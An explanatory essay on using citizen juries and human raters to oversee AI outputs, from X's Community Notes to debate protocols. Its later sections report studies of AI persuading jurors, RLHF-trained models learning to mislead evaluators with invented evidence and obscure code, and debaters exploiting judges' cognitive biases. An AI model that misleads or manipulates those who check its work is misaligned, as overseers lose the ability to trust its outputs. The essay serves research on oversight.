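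*Effects of Digital Jury Moderation on the Polarization of Social Media Users* compared a jury system with ordinary top-down moderation and found no significant effect on how polarised users were.

Chinese platforms routinely use juries of their own users. Besides Taobao's, Kwan and colleagues list tribunals at the second-hand marketplace Idle Fish (2017), the question-and-answer site Zhihu (2019) and the delivery company Meituan (2020). Users of the social media platforms Douyin and Sina Weibo vote on moderation cases without seeing each other's votes, according to *Digital jurors social media communal content moderation as civic participation* (2025).

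### Software that imitates jurors

Jury learning avoids the delay by predicting how particular people would vote. In the original test, 18 moderators of online communities chose the make-up of juries to judge whether comments were toxic. Gordon and colleagues found that the share of non-White members on these juries was 2.9 times that among the people who labelled a large existing dataset, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. Using the moderators' juries changed the result for 14% of comments.

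The software's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everyone. The software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. If replacing one simulated juror would restore the town hall photo, the case is close, and the network could send it to real people.

But the 14% figure shows only that the choice of jurors affects the result, not that the moderators chose well. The software may also predict badly on posts unlike the comments in its training data, and no juror reads the post, so none can notice the error.

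Later proposals, including Jan Leike's (described below), are meant to imitate how people discuss a question as well as how they vote.

### AI writes the notes and volunteers judge them

The largest trial of people judging AI outputs is on the social network X. Its Community Notes feature lets users add a short note, with sources, to a misleading post. Other users rate the note, and X displays it only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to write notes too. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed that people should remain the only judges of notes, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

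The raters are volunteers, not a jury drawn by lot, so they may not be typical of X's users or the public. But their ratings decide whether an AI-written note appears. This is the delay approach in practice, since X holds back every note until enough raters approve it.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

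| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as helpful | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rejected as unhelpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| No clear verdict | 85.8% | 77.9% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |

Timing probably explains much of the difference in acceptance. X showed AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, so a human had often written a note first. Later notes collect fewer ratings, which lowers their scores under X's formula. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18). They were also accepted more often (2.4% against 1.9%), but that difference could be due to chance.

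Raters in the political centre scored AI notes about ten percentage points higher than human ones. The advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and faster on the right. It was small or absent for posts about AI-generated content.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those accepted for display, while using 22% of the ratings. The number of notes accepted per day, from people and AI together, rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived.

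On 42% of the posts with an accepted note, no human had proposed a note. The researchers, who work on Community Notes, think this is because people saw the AI note and were satisfied with it, but some of those posts might never have attracted a human writer even without the AI note. On another 30%, no AI had proposed a note, so people still covered cases that AI writers missed.

X uses the raters' verdicts in several ways besides deciding which notes appear:

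- **Limiting each AI writer's output.** X subtracts a writer's rejected notes from its accepted ones and divides by its total. A writer with a result of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500.
- **Training.** The company trained one of its writing models on earlier notes and their ratings. Another model checks each draft against the 100 most recent accepted notes and 100 that raters had disliked.
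- **Withdrawing weak notes.** Software looks at new ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

Deleting notes early saves volunteers' time, but it gives the first few raters a lot of power. A note usually needs about ten ratings to be accepted, so some notes may be deleted before potential supporters see them.

The system also rewards AI writers for notes that both political sides find helpful, so an accurate note that one side dislikes may never appear. The process takes hours, too. Miller and colleagues report that the median post was about three hours old when it reached the largest of X's feeds for AI writers, and volunteers can start rating an AI note only after that. A note can still help people who see the post that evening, but someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain can't wait hours for volunteers to approve the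 answer.

### Voting on a model's behaviour

On the Inclusive.AI platform, where 114 Americans discussed a presidential debate clip, researchers tested whether DAO-style voting could set rules for a model. They recruited the participants online, rather than drawing them by lot like a jury, and paid them $30 each. After talking to a chatbot and then to each other, participants had 48 hours to vote on whether to keep the model as it was, have it give more specific facts, add a way for users to send feedback, or have it analyse the speakers' emotions.

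Sharma and colleagues randomly divided participants into four groups. In two groups, everyone had the same number of voting tokens, and in the other two, 20% of the people held 80% of the tokens. One group of each kind used ordinary weighted voting, and the other used quadratic voting, in which four tokens buy two votes and nine buy three, so large holders have less of an advantage.

"More specific facts" came first in all four groups, and participants gave it between 33% and 43% of their tokens on average. The paper concludes that voting methods significantly influence outcomes, but each group had at most 30 people, and a ten-point gap between groups that small could easily be due to chance. The evidence is better on how participants felt about the vote. They trusted quadratic voting and equal shares of tokens more. Some doubted that developers would act on the result, and the experiment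 did not require any developer to do so.

### Training on citizens' deliberations

In ordinary human feedback, a person usually compares two AI answers alone and picks the better one. The model learns which kind of answer people prefer, but not what would have changed their minds. Leike, who then worked at OpenAI, proposed training models on whole discussions instead. Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, set out four steps:

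1. Collect questions that depend on people's values, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss the questions, with an AI assistant to look up facts. Record the discussions, and have each person write a page or two about the experiences that shaped their views.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, using what they wrote about themselves.
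4. For a new question, have copies of the model play people with different backgrounds, discuss it and reach a decision.

Leike's reason was that a reasonably representative panel of real citizens costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, while AI systems face millions of such questions. A simulated panel could answer in minutes or hours.

ChatGPT could then have a button for contesting a response. Pressing it would start a simulated panel discussion about whether the response was appropriate, and the user could read it or join in. If the panel disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers and then be used in training.

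The recordings would show what ordinary feedback leaves out: people's reasons, the facts they learned and the compromises they accepted. In the gardener's case, an annotator might just mark the refusal as reasonable. A recorded discussion could show someone starting with that view, hearing how seasonal work pays, and deciding that the lender should look at a full year's income.

*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) gives some evidence that discussion changes people's judgements. When people judged the same material alone and then in small groups, the group judgements were not simply averages of the individual ones. In several cases, people reinterpreted the criteria or noticed different details. This doesn't show that the group judgements were better. The paper also compared a model trained on people's preferences with the original model. Evaluators preferred the trained model in 700 of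 2,100 comparisons and the original in 300, and were neutral in the other 1,100.

Leike acknowledged serious weaknesses. Most people would never take part, and those who did would have a great influence on the results. The model might reproduce stereotypes, and in 2023 it was hard to make one change its mind as a person would. No human would be responsible if a decision turned out badly. Leike therefore wanted to keep checking the simulations against real panels and to leave important decisions to people. Kohli found that AI judges share mistakes, so 12 simulated citizens running on one model may be much less varied than their backgrounds suggest.

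AI companies have experimented with public input, but mostly on general principles. Anthropic trained two small Claude models to test a constitution based on statements from the public. The company left out statements with little support, such as "AI should not give advice", and those on which groups of participants disagreed. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have both started such processes, but neither has fully built the results into its models.

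### Does any drawn jury have binding power over AI outputs?

A search of research papers found no scheme from 2026 or earlier that gives a randomly drawn jury binding power over an AI system's outputs. A company may have set one up without publishing a paper about it. Community Notes comes closest, because X follows its raters' verdicts on every AI-written note, but those raters are volunteers. *Alignment is social*, a talk on lessons from human societies, lists "true jury procedures" for overseeing models as something still to develop.

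Outside AI, panels of citizens chosen by lot are gaining formal power. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes a move towards binding influence and permanent bodies. Its example is East Belgium, where a permanent citizens' council can set the agenda. That is a much weaker power than overruling a particular decision. A jury's verdict would get the gardener's application reassessed only if the lender had agreed in advance to obey it or a law required the lender to do so.

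## Can people judge AI systems more capable than themselves?

Giving a jury power over an AI system makes sense only if the jurors can tell good outputs from bad ones. As AI systems improve, that becomes harder. The argument that juries will eventually fail goes like this:

1. A jury is useful only if checking an answer is easier than producing it. Otherwise the organisation needs jurors who could have done the work themselves.
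2. For some AI outputs, checking is not easier.
3. Developers who score a system by jury verdicts reward it for convincing jurors. If jurors can't check an answer, a convincing wrong one scores as well as a right one.

### When is checking easier than producing?

The best case for a jury is a mathematical proof written for a proof checker such as Lean, a program that tests every step against fixed rules. An AI system may need weeks of computing to find a proof of 100,000 lines, but an ordinary computer can check it far more quickly, and the jurors don't have to follow any of it. They only have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one people wanted, though even that may take a specialist. For example, if a mathematician asked whether an equation has any whole-number solutions and the file covers only positive numbers, the proof can be flawless and still not answer the question.

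Suppose an AI agent rewrites 30,000 lines of a hospital's prescription software, and a jury has to decide whether the change is safe. At 300 lines an hour, one careful reading takes 100 hours. Tests are faster, but they cover only the situations somebody thought of. A juror who finds a case where a patient gets a double dose can show it to the others in minutes, but nobody can show in minutes that no such case exists. The jury can therefore reject some bad changes with confidence, but its approval means only that nobody found a problem.

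Questions of value are different because people's preferences can set the standard. Suppose an AI system recommends sending more ambulances to patients with chest pain, which would make people with broken bones wait longer. If the health service has promised to follow a patient jury on such trade-offs, the jurors' preference is the standard, however capable the system is. But the jurors need to know how many lives the change would save. If that number comes from the system's own forecast and nobody can check it, they are no better off than the people reading the code.

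### How easily can AI persuade jurors?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. The strongest human group were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy issues and prepared for about eight hours. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points on a 100-point scale relative to a neutral chat, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

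AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People were bad at noticing false claims. Whether listeners thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

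Organisers who let an AI system explain its output to jurors should therefore limit the length of the explanation. The AI would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater. Most of the effect had faded when the researchers followed up five to ten months later, but a jury votes long before then.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a much weaker effect in everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot. For some, it argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a payment of $1,500 a month had shifted by one percentage point, which could be chance. A broader measure of opinion did show a small effect. One openly persuasive conversation shifted support by 21 points. The subject never came up for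 about 40% of the people with the covert chatbot.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations. Jurors, however, have to read the arguments in their case, so a hearing in which an AI system defends its own output is much more like the single open conversation than eight weeks of ordinary use. The experiment is more reassuring about the risk that a company might try to influence future jurors through its everyday chatbot.

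Both experiments measured opinions about policy, which can't be checked against a correct answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used questions with known answers. An AI assistant persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 48% of the time when it argued for a false one. Those participants weren't told whether they were right. When other participants were told, their reliance on misleading hints fell from 29% to 4%. Organisers could train jurors with feedback on cases with known answers, but they can't give feedback on outputs that nobody knows how to check.

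### What training on human ratings rewards

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes harder to spot. In one of the story tests, evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The models had learned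 to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that were harder to read.

Later work casts doubt on these numbers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training process had cut the stories so short that about 87% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted ratings never saw the stories. They fixed both faults and switched to a newer model in one of the three setups. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of stagnating while the predicted ratings went up. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

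The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but they show what happens when checking is impossible. The model couldn't find the right answer and its judge couldn't recognise one, so the training rewarded answers that sounded right. Once the judge had the story, the training rewarded accurate answers. A jury that can't follow a highly capable system's work is in the same position as the judge without the story, even if the developers' code has no bugs.

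### Two AI systems argue before a human judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. A juror who would never find the dangerous line in 30,000 lines of code might still understand the danger when the opposing AI points to it.

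Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. The debaters could quote from a text that the judges couldn't read. In an earlier trial, reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges made many of their mistakes by ending the debate too soon, which organisers can prevent by requiring another round.

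*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text. Participants judged claims about subjects such as quantum computers and nuclear fusion, then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy showed no real change among people who questioned a single AI adviser (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

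Debate helped, but people were still wrong about four times in ten. The percentages imply around 92 judges, so accuracy after debate has a margin of error of about ten points and may be little better than chance. Panels did better, reaching 65.3% accuracy when Carro and colleagues combined individual votes and gave confident judges more weight. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

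A debater can also win by exploiting the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that verdicts can shift towards the side that uses a tactic designed to trigger a bias. It suggests asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. Training on debates has had mixed results. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which it made models less likely to exploit flaws in their scoring, and another in which it improved accuracy but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

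Questions of value may have no true answer for the better debater to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) studied such questions and found that models argue better for the side they already favour. If two copies of one model debate the ambulance question, the jury may therefore be swayed towards that model's preference, even though both sides get equal time.

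### Smaller questions, experts and AI help

Organisers can also split a question into parts that jurors can check. Nobody can judge 30,000 lines of code at once, but a juror with some training could judge whether one function rounds a dose correctly. Splitting is less reliable if the answer depends on every part. If jurors judge each of 50 parts correctly 98% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they get all 50 right only 36% of the time. Two parts may also be safe separately but dangerous together, so someone still has to check how the parts interact.

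*QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) proposes splitting governance decisions into weighted criteria. Members of a DAO would score a funding proposal on each criterion, such as expected return, security and fit with the DAO's mission. A rejected applicant could then see which scores were low. But somebody has to choose the weights, and deciding how much security matters compared with expected return is a value judgement.

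Expert panels can judge harder outputs than lay jurors. Pharmacists and programmers would assess the prescription software better than randomly drawn patients. But such experts are scarce, and an AI system may surpass them too. Knowledge also gives only modest protection against persuasion. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

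Organisers can also test lay jurors against experts, an approach researchers call sandwiching. They choose problems that experts can solve but lay jurors can't solve on their own, give the jurors an AI assistant, and compare their verdicts with the experts' answers. This shows whether a procedure works on problems within the experts' ability, but not whether it works on harder ones.

An AI assistant may make jurors worse at their most important task, catching the AI's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people judged 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive answers. Panels of three were right 62.5% of the time without help, and the AI model was right 65.3% of the time. The panels and the model made different mistakes, so always picking the correct one when they disagreed would have raised accuracy to 78%.

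The researchers then tried two kinds of help. In one, a model suggested three possible answers with reasons. In the other, a model split the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| | No help | Three suggestions | Task split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items the model got wrong | 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Unsafe plans recognised | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

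Overall accuracy hardly changed when panels had help, but they caught far fewer of the model's errors. Of the roughly 347 mistakes the model would make in 1,000 items, panels without help would correct about 127, and panels that saw three suggestions would correct about 71. The help may not explain the whole difference, because the comparison isn't a clean experiment. Shi and colleagues also tested many rules for choosing between the human answer and the model's, and on average these did no better than relying on whichever source was more accurate.

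This tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees is called anchoring. Deep Funding's Verdict tool could cause it too, because it shows jurors the ratio an AI model would choose. A juror who would have valued one project at twice another might see a suggestion of six times and answer four. Deep Funding then scores competing models against that answer, which favours models that resemble the one that made the suggestion. Organisers could ask for the juror's own ratio before showing the suggestion. They could also hide the suggestion from a random half of the jurors and compare the two groups' answers to measure its effect.

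Some jurors may use AI without telling anyone, as many paid online workers did in the summarisation study that Zhang and colleagues cite. Rating an answer takes less effort than writing a summary, so fewer jurors may be tempted. But jurors who copy a chatbot don't help the panel catch what chatbots miss, which is its purpose.

### Should AI judge instead?

There is a good case for AI judges on questions of fact. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, five commercial models were right about 79% to 96% of the time after reading the debates, well above the human judges. Many of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so their lead may be smaller on new questions. Debate clearly improved the accuracy of only one of the five, GPT-5.2.

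Wen, Zhou and Huang tested whether language models could replace the token holders who settle disputed Polymarket bets through the oracle UMA. They asked five models about each of 259 disputed markets three times and took each model's majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's final outcome in 232 markets, or 89.58%, and the lowest-scoring model matched it in 71.43%. The researchers told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but nothing else stopped a model from finding the outcome online.

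A model could match every UMA outcome and still be wrong, because the votes may be wrong. An output stating that Ukraine had agreed to the mineral deal would have matched UMA's outcome, although there was no agreement. The match rate can't show whether a model repeats UMA's mistakes or avoids them.

UMA's voters also have their own interests. A Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, described in Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, found that nine wallets control nearly half the voting power in Polymarket disputes. In more than 300 disputes over the previous year, a voter had money on the market they were judging. To measure correctness, independent experts would have to judge the 27 markets where DeepSeek and UMA differed and a sample of those where they agreed. The same problem affects a study cited by Jansen and Verdot, in which an AI system's recommendations matched about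 97% of past human decisions in DAOs. If a few large holders made those decisions, the 97% measures how well the system predicts those holders' choices.

Gensyn, a company that works on such oracles, proposes letting an AI model answer first and allowing token holders to overturn it only by a large majority. If the model is wrong with probability *ε* and overturning it takes a share *α* of the votes, an attacker needs *α* to overturn a right answer, but only a little more than 1 − *α* to protect a wrong one. Gensyn measures the system's vulnerability as the larger of:

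(1 − *ε*)(1 − *α*) and *εα*

This is lowest when *α* = 1 − *ε*, which means requiring a 95% majority for a model that is wrong 5% of the time. Buying a false verdict is then very expensive when the model is right, but when it is wrong, anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes can block the correction. Gensyn acknowledges that a model's errors can be predictable, which would let people bet on them in advance, and that some questions, such as whether an outfit counts as a suit, may have no fixed answer.

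AI judges have biases that human jurors may not share. The order in which two answers appear should make no difference to the verdict, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that reversing it changed a small model's verdict 32% of the time and stronger models' verdicts between 12% and 15% of the time.

### Predicting a verdict and having the right to give one

If a model correctly predicted 95% of a patient jury's verdicts, the health service could use it to give patients a quick estimate of what the jury would say, or to find cases that need a hearing. But its accuracy wouldn't give it the right to decide cases, just as an accurate opinion poll can't replace an election.

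How much this matters depends on the question. Patients want to know whether a chatbot's diagnosis was correct. If biopsy results show that an AI judge is right more often than a jury, patients have no reason to prefer the jury's opinion, and the health service should rely on the AI judge and keep testing it against new results. The ambulance question is different because no later result will show which patients should have waited. The jurors' answer counts because the health service agreed to follow it, and the service has made no such agreement about a model that predicts their answer.

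Predictions of jury verdicts also go out of date. If waiting times for broken bones doubled, patients might change their minds about the trade-off, but a model trained on old verdicts would keep giving the old answer. The health service would notice only if it kept holding juries. It could still use one AI system to forecast the effects of each option and another to look for errors in the forecast. If it also compared past forecasts with what happened, jurors would know how far to trust the numbers before deciding who should wait.
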